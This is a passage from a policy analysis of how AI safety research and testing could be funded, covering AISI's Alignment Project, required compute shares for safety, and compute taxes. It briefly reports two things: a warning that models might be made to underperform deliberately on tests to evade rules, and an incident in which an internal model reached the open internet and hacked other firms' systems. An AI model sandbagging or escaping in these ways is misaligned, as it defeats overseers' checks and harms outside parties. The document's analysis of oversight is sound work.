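As with other shared safety capacity, whoever builds a test gets only part of its value. Suppose that spending £*I* million on a test is worth £8√*I* million to society. The best amount to spend is £16 million, which brings benefits of £32 million. A company that captures a quarter of the value gains only £2√*I* million, so it spends £1 million, a sixteenth of the best amount. The size of the shortfall depends on the formula chosen for this example, but in Esposito and Zhang's model there is always a shortfall.

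An industry fund could in principle pay the missing £15 million. Esposito and Zhang give two further reasons for an independent institution. Publishing test questions that are still in use ruins them, so someone the public trusts has to keep them secret while being open about the method. Developers also gain from steering a test towards what their own models do well, and they gain more as regulators and customers rely on the scores. Tax funding reduces that pressure, as it does for CAISI, but Esposito and Zhang call for "public or quasi-public investment", which could also come from an independent charity with secure funding. Their argument supports public money for testing more strongly than it supports testing by civil servants.

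AISI gives away Inspect, its software for running tests, along with dozens of ready-made tests. Inspect keeps its value because it contains no test answers. The ready-made tests will lose value faster because anyone can train models on them, so AISI has to keep paying for new ones.

### The Alignment Project

AISI's Alignment Project pays outside researchers to work on AI alignment. It began in July 2025 with more than £15 million, grants of up to £1 million, and up to £5 million in cloud credits from Amazon Web Services, according to the government's announcement, *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The initial sum, about $20 million, was large for the field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* calculated that Open Philanthropy, the field's largest charitable funder, had spent around $12 million on technical alignment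 and oversight projects in 2024.

By February 2026 the total had reached £27 million, of which OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth. The public funders and research bodies are AISI, UK Research and Innovation, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes, and the Canadian research organisation CIFAR. The participating companies are OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. The rest are philanthropic and investment funds, namely Schmidt Sciences, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Halcyon Futures, the Safe AI Fund, Sympatico Ventures and Renaissance Philanthropy.

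Google and Meta are not on the list, though both can use whatever the researchers publish. Google also publishes a good deal of its own safety research, which makes its absence look less like free riding. CIFAR's programme pays for the projects of four researchers in Canada, according to Amii (2026), an institute where two of them work, so some of the money is less pooled than it appears.

AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and chose the final 60 with help from outside experts (AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*). The grants average about £450,000 per project. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Both communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the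 reasoning. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose outcome follows a known probability distribution, which might let developers steer a model away from unwanted behaviour. Economists led by Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying, among other things, how an AI system's behaviour changes when its designers make it forget. The grants are less than ten months old, so it is too early to judge the research.

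The British government relies on Amazon for these researchers' computing even though it has its own supercomputers. At AIRR's price, £5 million buys 1.6 million chip-hours, which Isambard-AI could supply in 12 days. But AIRR accepts only projects in Britain, and the grantees work in eight countries. Rules that keep the benefits of public computing at home make it harder to use that computing for a global public good.

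Through the project, AISI also raises money from companies whose models it tests. OpenAI's contribution is less than a tenth of AISI's annual budget and goes to outside researchers, so it gives OpenAI little influence over the testers. Britain's new biosecurity programme depends much more on developers. Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic will offer the programme up to £200 million in model credits. At face value, that is more than the £165 million the government will spend on the programme's new laboratory and on countermeasures against disease.

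At Anthropic's rate of spending in the first half of 2026, the Alignment Project's £27 million would pay for less than 18 hours of the company's compute. The funding has also been irregular. In February 2026 the government promised a second round that summer, in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The AI Security Institute (AISI) now says on the programme's website, *The Alignment Project*, that applications are closed and a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, though it expects to offer other academic grants. No law obliges any of the funders to pay for another round.

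## A required share of compute for safety research

A government can also require each AI developer to use a minimum share of its own compute for safety research. The amount would grow as the companies grew, and it would not depend on further grants. The main AI laws in the United States and Europe contain no such rule. The most detailed proposal so far combines a minimum for safety research with a much larger minimum for serving customers.

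### Minimum shares for customers and safety

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, offers several ways for US law to slow AI development. One would require leading developers to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and, eventually, at least 25% for published safety research, leaving at most 5% for developing stronger models. A company that didn't want to do the research could donate that 25% to outside non-profits.

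The 100-chip lab modelled on Anthropic's spending has about 34 chips serving users, 4 on safety research, and 62 on capability research and internal work. To comply, it would have to move 57 of those 62 chips, 36 to serving users and 21 to safety research.

AI development would slow greatly but wouldn't stop. Gan assumes that the pace of capability research rises with the square root of its compute, so four times the chips would only double the pace. On that assumption, going from 62 chips to 5 would cut the pace to about 28% of its previous level. The AI Futures Project expects the published safety work to advance capability about as much as another 5% of compute would, which raises the figure to 40%. New chips would restore some of the lost speed each year.

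The customer minimum is meant to take compute away from capability research while letting companies earn money from that compute. It adds no safety findings. A safety minimum alone would limit capability research poorly, because the racing labs in Gan's model respond to a required 25% safety share by putting all their remaining compute into capability research.

Companies could try to get around the customer minimum. A lab might sell computing to an outside firm that used it to generate training data for the lab, or it might train new models on records of its customers' use. The AI Futures Project would therefore have developers agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customer data. The ban on training on customer data would also stop developers from learning from ordinary conversations that went badly.

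The safety minimum would start at about 5%, low enough to do little harm if a company spent it all on capability research. For OpenAI at the end of 2025, 5% would have been about 87,000 H100-equivalents, 17 times the capacity of NAIRR, America's public research programme. If OpenAI had donated all of it to the 350 or so researchers whom the Center for AI Safety's cluster has supported, each would have had the equivalent of about 250 H100s. Few of them could have used that many well, so required donations would need to grow slowly or come with money for staff. The rule would also have to define which non-profits qualify, or companies could favour groups that study convenient subjects.

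### Publication instead of a definition of safety

Any required share is hard to enforce because safety and capability research overlap and a company knows far more about its own experiments than a regulator does. The AI Futures Project avoids most of this problem by asking auditors to check only that the company has published the work.

The method relies on free riding. A company that used its safety compute for capability research would pay the whole cost and then have to give the results to its competitors, and a training trick is worth much less once every rival has it. But the company loses little commercially by sharing safety results, and it has to spend the compute anyway.

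By default, companies would publish the results of every job run on this compute, along with the code. Some exceptions would be approved in advance, such as code that reveals a model's architecture. Researchers could ask auditors to let them withhold more, case by case. The auditors would see the full records and make sure that any advance in capability was published. If the rule produced safety progress without too much capability progress, the government would raise the minimum share towards 25%.

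A company would have good reason to keep its best methods out of work it had to publish. Its safety team might then study an older or simplified model, and a monitor that catches bad behaviour in that model could miss it in the one customers use. More openness makes the rule easier to enforce but the research less relevant to the most advanced systems. The AI Futures Project is unsure how much openness to require, which is one reason it wants the required share to start at 5%.

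Publication also does not ensure quality. A company could meet its quota with very large experiments that need few people and answer minor questions. Outside researchers would see that the work was poor, but the company would still have complied with the requirement.

The AI Futures Project considers an auditor-based version a serious competitor. Auditors would confirm that the compute went to safety research and estimate how much the company could gain by using any capability insights in its own models. The government would then adjust the minimum to allow for that gain. Researchers could work on the company's best models without exposing its secrets, but auditors under pressure from the company would again have to judge what counts as safety research. Other labs would also learn less from the research.

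### What extra safety compute buys

More compute for safety means less for customers or for capability research. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan works out which of these two uses should be cut. The paper follows one regulated lab through the same takeoff period as the race model. The lab has the same three uses of compute: serving customers (45%), capability research (50%) and safety research (5%).

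If the required compute comes from serving customers, they get less service, but new models arrive on schedule. If it comes from capability research, new models arrive later. As in the race model, the delay allows more learning about safety but prolongs exposure to danger. Here, customers also wait longer for better services.

Gan measures the speed of safety learning against its speed at a 5% share:

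*y* = ½ + ½ × √(*s*/5%),

where *s* is the safety share. Half of the learning needs no dedicated compute, because a lab learns some things by studying models already in use. The other half rises with the square root of the share.

If the regulator raises the safety share from 5% to 14.77%, taking all the extra compute from customers, the new share is 2.95 times the old one. The square root of 2.95 is 1.72, so *y* is 0.5 + (0.5 × 1.72), or 1.36. The lab learns 36% faster with almost three times the safety compute. At the AI Futures Project's 25%, it would learn 62% faster with five times the safety compute.

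The figure of 14.77% comes from Gan's limit on customers' losses, which is 11.5% of the value of their services over the takeoff period. Customers' share of compute falls from 45% to 35.2%, a cut of 22%, but they lose only about half that percentage of the value because they give up the least valuable uses first.

The table shows the risk of catastrophe for two assumed levels of danger. The two rules that raise safety spending each cost customers 11.5%.

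| Safety spending | Risk if AI is very dangerous | Risk in the milder case |
|---|---|---|
| 5% throughout | 75% | 25% |
| 14.77% throughout | 58% | 16% |
| Most of it early | 51% | 14% |

The starting risks are assumptions, so the lower figures are not forecasts. As in the race model, the 75% risk and the effectiveness of safety research are both based on the AI Futures Project's worked example. These are the model's most important inputs, and the same group proposed the minimum shares, so the results can't count as independent support for its proposal. The 25% risk matches a forecasting group's 2022 estimate of the chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100. If safety research were less effective, so that a 12-month pause cut the 75% risk to 50% instead of the assumed 40%, early spending would leave it at 58% instead of 51%.

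### Why the model spends early

The best rule Gan found for customer-funded safety requires more than a third of compute to go to safety at first. The share then falls in steps and is back at 5% by the time capability is halfway to its endpoint. A simpler rule, which requires 26% for the first three tenths of the climb in capability and 5% after that, does nearly as well, leaving a risk of 52%.

Devoting compute to safety research early works partly because the knowledge gained reduces the danger at every later stage. It also takes less away from customers, because the lab has fewer chips at that point and its models are still relatively weak.

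The AI Futures Project would do the opposite and raise the minimum from 5% to 25%. The two plans are compatible only if the low minimum comes before the dangerous period. The AI Futures Project recommends trying a minimum of 5% to 20% immediately, so that companies and auditors can learn how publication works. A government that waited until AI could automate software engineering and then started at 5% would miss the months when, by Gan's numbers, safety compute is most valuable.

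The case for spending early assumes that better models won't speed up safety research, which may be wrong. In Gan's baseline, they speed up only capability research, by tenfold over the takeoff period. The AI Futures Project expects more capable models to help with alignment too, so it places more value on extra time late in the process. It criticises its own minimum shares for this reason, since a constant share gains most of its time while models are still fairly weak. In Gan's model, later spending could be better only if safety research became more than 3.2 times as productive over the period. That seems possible if AI does most of the research.

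### When capability research should give up the compute

Gan compares the two sources by how much danger each removes for a given loss of service to customers. A percentage point of compute taken from capability research removes 25% more danger than one taken from customers, and it delays the end of the takeoff period by only about three days. Even halving the lab's research share, from 50% to 25%, would lengthen the period only from 18 months to 22, because new chips keep arriving and research slows by less than its compute falls.

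In the model, even a short delay is worthwhile only if customers would have less than 63.5% of compute after the takeoff period. Above that share, they would lose less by giving up some of their own compute for safety research than from the delay caused by taking it from capability research. Capability research ends with the takeoff period, and its chips become available to customers. If customers could use all of them, their share would jump to 95%, so they would lose a lot from each month of delay. They would lose much less if they couldn't use any.

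The threshold depends heavily on some of the assumptions. If it is above about 95%, capability research is the cheaper source no matter how many chips customers could use.

| Change from Gan's baseline | Threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 63.5% |
| Capability research starts with 65% of compute, not 50% | 97.4% |
| Capability research starts with 35% of compute | 46.6% |
| Nine tenths of safety learning needs no dedicated compute, not half | 116.0% |
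| Customers may lose 34.5% of the value of their services, not 11.5% | 106.5% |
| The value of services falls off more slowly as customers get more compute | 42.9% |
| The takeoff period lasts 36 months, not 18 | 60.9% |

The share of compute a lab already uses for capability research matters because that research has diminishing returns. Taking one chip from 65 slows research by about 0.8%, while taking one from 35 slows it by about 1.4%. Gan finds that the next chip should always come from capability research when it has more than 64% of compute.

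Anthropic's accounts show that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, up from at least 62% in 2025. Gan concludes that extra compute for safety should come from slowing capability work rather than from customers who already get less compute than they would buy.

The accounts support this conclusion less firmly than the 73% suggests, because that figure includes free users, safety research and the company's internal use. Subtracting roughly 7 points for free users and 4 for safety leaves about 62%, just under the threshold, and some of that is internal use. The answer could also differ between labs, since OpenAI spent only about half of its compute budget on research in 2025. A law that set shares for the whole industry could not easily allow for such differences.

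In Gan's baseline, timing matters more than the choice between the two sources. Moving safety spending to the start lowers the risk by almost 7 percentage points, and also allowing cuts to capability research lowers it by less than one additional point. If capability research had 65% of compute and customers couldn't use the freed chips, those cuts would lower the risk by 8.5 points.

The overlap between safety and capability research is a bigger problem for a regulator that has to fix the shares in advance. Gan tried 13 versions of how safety research might work. When safety research didn't also advance capability, the regulator's fixed rule came within 0.15 points of the best available choice. When it did, the gap could reach 5.9 points, because the regulator could have required more safety research at the same cost to customers. Publishing the research would help, since outsiders could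 see how much of it improved capability.

### Developer or data-centre owner

When a developer rents its chips, the law could place the duty on the developer, which decides how to use them, or on the owner, which keeps its own records of their use. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argued in *Governing Through the Cloud* that owners should have legal responsibilities similar to banks' duty to help stop money laundering. Owners would protect models from theft, keep records, verify what customers do, and cut off those who break the rules.

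Owners know how much compute each customer uses because they bill for it. Heim and colleagues think owners could use basic technical data to tell training from inference. But without access to the customer's code and data, an owner can't tell what kind of data a model was trained on or whether the customer ran a particular safety test. Future chips and software might let customers prove such details without revealing anything else.

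This is enough to check a developer's total compute but not the two minimum shares. An AI agent that writes code for a paying customer and one that writes code for the lab's own researchers are both doing inference, but only the first counts towards the 70%. Training a model for research on deception may also look the same from outside as training a commercial model.

The developer's own records are more useful. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) rates measuring a lab's compute use as moderately to highly feasible, because companies probably track it closely to control costs. The main difficulty is sorting the uses into categories. The duty therefore belongs with the developer, with auditors inside the company to check the categories.

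Owners would still need to help verify a lab's total compute, because a percentage means little if the total is wrong. OpenAI rents from several companies, and none of them can see all its compute. Suppose a lab rents 60 chips from one company and 40 from another, but reports only the 60. It could claim a 25% safety share with 15 chips instead of the required 25. If both owners had to report to the regulator, the missing 40 would be easy to find. Google and Meta own their computing, so no outside owner can check their figures. Heim and colleagues would apply the rules to in-house computing as well, but the auditor would have to verify both the total and the safety share without an outside owner's records.

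Requiring owners to set aside the safety compute themselves would cover too much, because it would count chips that Google and Meta use for advertising and recommendations. It would also cover too little when data centres are rented, because the owner would have no say over the customer's models or research.

Since 2024, governments have used cloud companies mainly to control who can use advanced computing. Heim and colleagues' case study was a US executive order that called for cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report when they trained very capable models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A January 2026 export rule in the Federal Register requires recipients of certain chips sold to China to screen for unauthorised remote users. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that, since 19 November 2026, the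 operator of an overseas data centre can need a US licence to supply significant computing power to a company headquartered in China, even if the chips are already on site. A bill covered in *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026) would let American cloud companies report suspected misuse voluntarily.

These measures give owners practice in finding out who is renting their chips. A safety minimum depends on what the chips are used for, which is harder to find out. *Beyond Training* (2026) examines why it is hard to extend customer checks from training to inference. A training run has one large, identifiable customer, while inference involves huge numbers of small requests, often generated by software, and monitoring each one would intrude on users' privacy. Capable open models also run on computers that no large cloud company controls. A minimum share for the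 biggest developers would avoid some of these problems, because auditors would need totals and samples rather than a record of every request.

### What the law requires now

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act place duties on the developers of the most powerful models, but none sets how much they must spend on safety research.

| Law | Planning and risk management | Serious incidents |
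|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks | report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| RAISE Act | publish a similar framework | report within 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | test models, and assess and reduce their systemic risks | report without undue delay |

The two state laws also cover models that a company uses only internally, as the Institute for Progress explains in a report on AI systems that automate AI research. SB 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic dangers. But the Institute points out that neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose a recent incident in which an internal model got onto the open internet and hacked into other companies' systems.

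A developer could write a good framework, report every incident and still give safety research 1% of its compute. The European law comes closest to a spending rule, because it requires companies to reduce systemic risks, which takes some spending. But regulators would judge the measures a company took rather than its budget. The duty also applies to the company's own models, so the company could meet it with private safeguards that help no other lab.

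Proposals for a federal law mostly follow the same approach. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) asks Congress to build on the state laws with risk evaluations, published frameworks, yearly audits, incident reports, protection against model theft, and penalties. It does not ask for a minimum share of compute for safety research, although OpenAI's voluntary 20% pledge had already shown that a company's own promise may secure little.

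The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, could provide assessors to check a minimum share of compute for safety research, if Congress added one. Under the 19 November outline that Kasanmascheff describes, assessors would work on site at developers that had spent at least $5 billion on AI development in three years. Anthropic spent more than that on compute for research, training and internal use in the first half of 2026 alone. The assessors would have access to internal models and staff, and the Commerce Department could order a company to fix persistent faults.

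A reasonable argument against a required share is that nobody knows the right share, and a fixed percentage rewards using compute whether or not that makes anyone safer. A lab that found a way to make its models safe with little compute would still have to use up its quota. Estimates of how much is needed vary widely. Gan cites a 2024 call by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for at least a third of research budgets to go to safety and ethical use, which would be about 22 of the 66 research chips in the earlier example.

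A minimum share of compute is a crude tool, but governments could use it sooner than a limit on the danger itself, which regulators can't yet measure reliably. The AI Futures Project would eventually prefer a limit on each company's risk, set by outside assessors, because that would reward anything that made AI safer. But the project also thinks a hostile or incompetent government could misuse risk estimates more easily than compute shares, which apply equally to every company and leave less room for judgement.

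### Waiting for a danger threshold

The Institute for Progress would wait for clear evidence of danger before encouraging companies to move compute. CAISI, the government's testing centre, would write guidelines with the industry on which kinds of automated AI research carry severe risks and how to recognise them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would consider incentives to move its compute and staff away from that research and into work that could include serving customers, building new applications, making models safer, or strengthening society's defences.

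The Institute's examples of possible thresholds include a model that can help design and make an effective biological weapon cheaply, a series of harmful incidents involving misaligned AI, and capabilities improving faster than a certain rate. It does not argue that current conditions justify moving resources.

This approach imposes little burden if the dangers never appear. It might also appeal to people who disagree about AI's future, since someone who doubts that AI research will speed up dramatically should expect the threshold to have no effect. A permanent 25% minimum would impose the same burden whether or not research sped up.

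But safety research takes time, and a threshold delays it until the danger is close. In Gan's model, the most valuable safety work happens at the beginning. A lab can reassign its chips in days, but capability researchers can't become alignment experts that quickly, and new experiments need time to produce results. The Institute wants the guidelines to include plans for moving researchers and for keeping the companies commercially viable. These plans would shorten the delay but not eliminate it.

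Somebody also has to notice when a company crosses the threshold. The most capable models may exist only inside the company, and CAISI can't require access to them. The AI Futures Project warns that developers might make their models deliberately underperform in tests to avoid stricter rules, though it expects good auditors to detect this. It also worries that a government that plans to act later may change its mind, or may agree that it is time to act only after more dangerous models have arrived.

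In practice, the two groups disagree mainly about what should happen before the danger is obvious. The AI Futures Project's members are confident that capability research should be cut heavily only from roughly the point when AI can fully automate software engineering, which is itself a kind of threshold. They disagree with each other about whether to slow down sharply before then, but all support a moderate trial now.

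A permanent 5% minimum with a trigger for raising it would combine parts of both plans. If Anthropic's sample week in July was typical, about 4% of its compute already goes to safety, so the company would need to add only about one percentage point. A requirement to publish the results and code from all the research done with that 5% would probably be harder to meet.

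## A tax on compute to pay for safety

Requiring companies to set aside a share of their compute for safety leaves the safety work inside those companies. A government can instead tax compute and spend the money on research and testing that no developer controls. A high enough tax also makes companies use less compute. A tiny charge on chips would pay for public testing many times over, but a charge large enough to slow dangerous development would be among the heaviest taxes on any industry.

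### Charging for harm to outsiders

A corrective tax charges a buyer for harm that the purchase does to other people. The economist Arthur Pigou made the case for such taxes in 1920. Ideally the tax equals the part of the harm that the buyer ignores.

Suppose a developer can rent a block of chips for 10, and using them causes outsiders an expected harm of 3. If the work is worth 12 to the developer, the developer rents the chips and gains 2, but society loses 1. A tax of 3 raises the developer's cost to 13, so it drops the project. If the work is worth 15, the developer pays the tax and goes ahead, which is the right outcome because the work is worth more than the rent and the harm combined.

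The government collects 3 from the project worth 15 and nothing from the one worth 12. A tax that discourages a lot of harmful activity therefore raises little money from it, so a compute tax meant to fund safety needs companies to keep buying compute.

*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026), a survey of possible AI taxes, distinguishes three purposes: correcting harm, sharing out AI's gains and costs, and paying for oversight. A corrective tax has to follow the harmful activity closely, while a tax that pays for oversight only needs to fall on something easy to measure, at a rate that covers the cost. American tobacco companies already pay fees that fund the government's regulation of tobacco. A similar fee on AI would have an advantage over donations, because a company could not withdraw its money from a tester whose findings it disliked. But the law would have to reserve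 the money for safety, or it could go into the general budget.

### What safety might be worth

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, estimates what a society should be willing to pay. In the model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing a one-off risk that AI kills everyone. The risk arrives at the end of a fixed period, and people care only about their own remaining lives. The main case uses these inputs:

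- The period lasts ten years, and the risk is 1% if nobody spends anything.
- Spending can remove at most half of the risk.
- Spending one year's national income (GDP) would remove half of that removable part.
- A life is worth $10 million, in line with the values American agencies use when they set safety rules.

The best choice is then to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. When Jones changes the inputs one at a time, the best level of spending falls to 5.9% if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, and rises to 29.5% if people also care about one future generation.

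The numbers are large because lives are worth so much compared with income. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to a person whose life is worth $10 million, which is more than American GDP per person, about $85,000. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP when it faced a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn inputs. The best amount to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. It was zero in a third of the runs, because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. In the main case, lowering the assumed starting risk from 1% to 0.1% brings the best amount to zero.

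The weakest input is the effectiveness of spending, because nobody has measured how much risk a billion dollars of safety research removes. Jones's formula also assumes that the first dollars do the most good. The results give good reason to think a society could rationally spend far more than it does now, but they don't reliably show exactly how much.

They are also far more than a tax on chips could raise. Epoch AI puts the world's capital spending on AI chips and data centres at close to $1 trillion a year, about 3% of American GDP. In Jones's main case, the United States alone would spend five times that amount on safety. Raising even 1% of American GDP would require a levy of about 33% on the whole world's AI capital spending.

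Jones expects AI labs to cause "huge externalities" and ends the paper by asking, "Should we tax GPUs and use the revenue to fund safety research?" (GPUs are the most common type of AI chip.) Jones doesn't answer the question.

### When dearer chips make AI less safe

Part of the answer depends on what developers cut when chips cost more. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers who buy compute and split it between performance, which helps them win a race, and safety. Two equations describe what the compute produces:

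*p* = *B* × *X*ₚ^*β*

*s* = *A* × *X*ₛ^*α* × *p*^(−*θ*)

*X*ₚ and *X*ₛ are the compute spent on performance and safety, *p* is performance, and *s* is the odds that the developer avoids a disaster. *A* and *B* are constants, and *α* and *β* set how quickly each kind of work improves with more compute. The important number is *θ*, which measures how much harder a more capable system is to make safe.

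Suppose *α* and *β* are both 0.5, and a developer starts with 4 to 1 odds of avoiding disaster, or an 80% chance. Chips then become so expensive that the developer cuts the compute it uses for performance and the compute it uses for safety to a quarter of their earlier levels. Performance halves. The reduction in safety work also halves the odds of avoiding disaster, but the weaker system is easier to make safe, which multiplies the odds by 2^*θ*.

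| *θ* | Odds after the price rise | Chance of avoiding disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.8 to 1 | 74% |
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 8 to 1 | 89% |

In general, more expensive compute makes identical developers safer only if *θ* is greater than *α*/*β*. The example keeps the split between performance and safety fixed. Jensen and colleagues let competing developers choose the split and found that the rule held in every case they tested by computer, though they did not prove the rule.

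A chip tax could backfire if safety needs grow slowly with performance, because it would cut safety research without making the problem much easier. Jensen and colleagues think a strong conflict between safety and performance is more likely, but their evidence is thin. They cite a 2022 experiment in which language models became more helpful and more harmless at similar rates as they grew, which is, if anything, evidence against a strong conflict. Nobody has measured *θ* for the most capable models of 2026.

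Subsidies can backfire too. If one developer gets a modest discount on all its compute, its rival may neglect safety to keep up, even when the discount goes to the more safety-conscious developer. In the model, an enormous discount improves safety because the rival can no longer compete, which leaves the favoured developer free to concentrate on safety. But this creates a near-monopoly, and it works only if the developer has no reason to hurry once its rivals have fallen behind.

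A subsidy for safety work alone is more promising. If the developer in the example quadruples its safety compute and leaves performance unchanged, its odds double to 8 to 1 whatever the value of *θ*. But the developer might also raise performance, since it can spend the money it saves on safety on more capability research, and the labs in Gan's race model speed up when safety improves. The government would also have to distinguish safety compute from other compute, which is a difficulty for required shares too.

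Jensen's summary of the paper, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, concludes that changing prices alone is not an especially promising way to improve safety. It suggests compute discounts for developers that pass a safety audit, which would reward a safe system instead of a large safety budget. A government could do this by taxing all compute and refunding part of the tax to developers that pass.

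### One percent of a trillion dollars

One percent of $1 trillion is $10 billion a year, a thousand times the $10 million that Congress allowed CAISI, the US testing centre, for 2026.

A much smaller levy would be enough for testing. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* describes a House draft from June 2026 that would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI until 2029. A levy of 0.01% would cover that and add $3 to the price of a $30,000 chip. The full $10 billion would be hard to spend well. Funding all 800 or so applications to Britain's Alignment Project at its average grant would cost about $480 million, less than 5% of that amount. Some of the applications were presumably not worth funding. A government would have to start small and train more researchers and testers before it could use the rest.

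The $1 trillion is also a global total. An American levy would miss data centres abroad unless it covered chips that American companies install there.

At 1%, the levy would hardly discourage anyone. Chips were already scarce in 2026, and when supply can't grow quickly, a tax comes mostly out of the sellers' profits, while buyers still use every available chip. A shortage is therefore a good time to tax chips for revenue, though a small tax is unlikely to slow AI development.

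### Problems with taxing chips

The tax would be the same on a chip used to recommend videos as on one used to train a model to find security flaws. The five largest AI labs probably use less than half of the world's compute. If new chips go to similar uses, most of a $10 billion levy would come from chips used for cloud customers, advertising, smaller developers and scientific computing. Safety researchers would also pay the tax on their own chips.

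Faivre and Cen compare several narrower taxes. A tax on tokens, the units of text that models process for customers, would not cover most of the training of new models. A tax on rented compute would not cover Google and Meta when they use their own data centres, unless it also applied to internal use. A tax on models above a certain size would encourage developers to build just below the limit. Governments could instead exempt companies whose models score well on safety tests, but companies would then have a reason to train for the tests.

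A flat chip tax is a poor way to discourage dangerous work because it taxes harmless work equally. It can still pay for testing, much as a fuel tax funds roads even though careful drivers pay it too. At 0.01%, the tax would be too small to influence a hospital's or university's decisions.

Owners could also avoid the tax by building elsewhere. Avoiding a 1% levy on a $10 billion data centre would save $100 million, but a few months' delay could easily cost more. A 30% levy would be worth moving to avoid. Faivre and Cen suggest coordinating rates between countries, or taxing the use of AI services, because customers are harder to move than data centres. In November 2026, President Trump said that American companies that build AI data centres abroad would face "a tremendous tax", but he gave no details and had not yet told his own officials, according to Associated Press' *US tech companies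 that build AI data centers in other countries*.

The hardest part of designing a corrective tax is setting the rate, because catastrophic AI risk, unlike reliability on the electricity grid, has no market price. With Jones's inputs, the rate varies widely with the assumed risk. A 1% risk to 340 million Americans, each with a life valued at $10 million, is an expected loss of $34 trillion. Ten years of AI capital spending at the current pace comes to $10 trillion, so each dollar spent would cause $3.40 of expected harm and the tax would be 340%. With a risk of 0.01%, it would be 3.4%. The calculation also makes the tax look better than it should, because it spreads the danger evenly over all chips when a few training runs may cause most of it.

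Faivre and Cen reply that a government unsure of the harm can choose a low rate. A low rate would correct only part of the problem, but it would still raise money and do little damage to useful work. This is a sound answer if the tax is meant to fund oversight, because the government can set the rate to raise the budget it needs. The answer is weaker if the tax itself is meant to prevent a catastrophe, because a company can treat even a high tax as a cost of doing business, and payment doesn't undo irreversible harm.

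### When developers and regulators disagree about risk

A government could wait until harm happens and then charge the developer, so that it doesn't have to estimate the harm in advance. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) shows that this works if the developer and the rest of society agree about the risk, but not if the developer is more optimistic.

Suppose releasing a model would earn a developer 50, and a failure would cost the public 1,000. The regulator puts the chance of failure at 10%, so it expects harm of 100 and would prefer no release. The developer puts the chance at 2%, so it expects a bill of 20 and releases the model, honestly believing that it is worth releasing.

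Limited liability makes this worse. If the developer can pay no more than the 50 it earned, it expects a bill of only 5, even if it accepts the regulator's 10% risk estimate. The larger the possible disaster, the less a later bill can influence the developer's decision.

A charge before release, based on the regulator's own estimate, would stop this developer, because 100 is more than 50. But regulators often want a limited trial instead of a full release or a ban. A trial exposes some people to harm and reveals how dangerous the model is. A developer's preferred trial size depends on its private beliefs, so the right charge depends on them too. If the regulator asked about these beliefs, developers would exaggerate their worry to pay less. A single rate for everyone would make some trials too large and others too small.

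Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend a two-step rule. The regulator first either allows full release or limits the developer to a trial with a fixed number of users. After the trial, it approves the AI system or orders its withdrawal. In their model, this rule produces the best result for society without anyone having to know what the developer believes. They compare it to the sandboxes in which financial regulators let firms try new products on a few customers.

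The result depends on the regulator's beliefs, because the model uses them to measure society's welfare. A regulator that exaggerated the danger would block useful products and still count as acting optimally. The model also has one developer, so it leaves out the race between developers. The trial begins only once the AI model exists, so it can't prevent an accident during training or inside the company. If a release can't be reversed, there is no trial, and the regulator either allows or forbids the release.

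Economists have not ruled out taxes. Guerreiro and colleagues note that a 2025 paper by Gans (not Gan, the author of the race model) found that a charge before release could achieve the best outcome. In their own model, unlike Gans's, developers hold differing beliefs that the regulator can't see. Public disagreements between leading AI researchers about the size of the risk suggest that this assumption is more realistic.

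None of this counts against a small levy to fund oversight. Developers would pay it on the chips they buy, whatever they believe about the danger. The levy could also pay for the skilled testers a regulator needs if it approves models after trials.

### Taxes on data centres in 2026

Several American politicians have proposed taxes on data centres or AI companies, and in 2026 Virginia introduced the country's first tax on data centres' electricity use. The state kept its sales-tax exemption for data-centre equipment, according to TaxProf Blog's *Virginia Rewrites the Tax Bargain for AI Data Centers* (2026), so it still makes chips cheaper to buy even though it now taxes the electricity used to run them.

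The federal proposals differ widely in what they would tax:

| Sponsor | Proposed tax | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Ron Wyden | share of data centres' revenue, rate undecided | draft bill |
| Ruben Gallego | 10% of data centres' revenue | policy paper |
| Bernie Moreno | equal to the state and local incentives a data centre receives | bill |
| Elizabeth Warren | rises with data centres' energy use | article |
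| Bernie Sanders | 50% of large AI companies' stock | bill |

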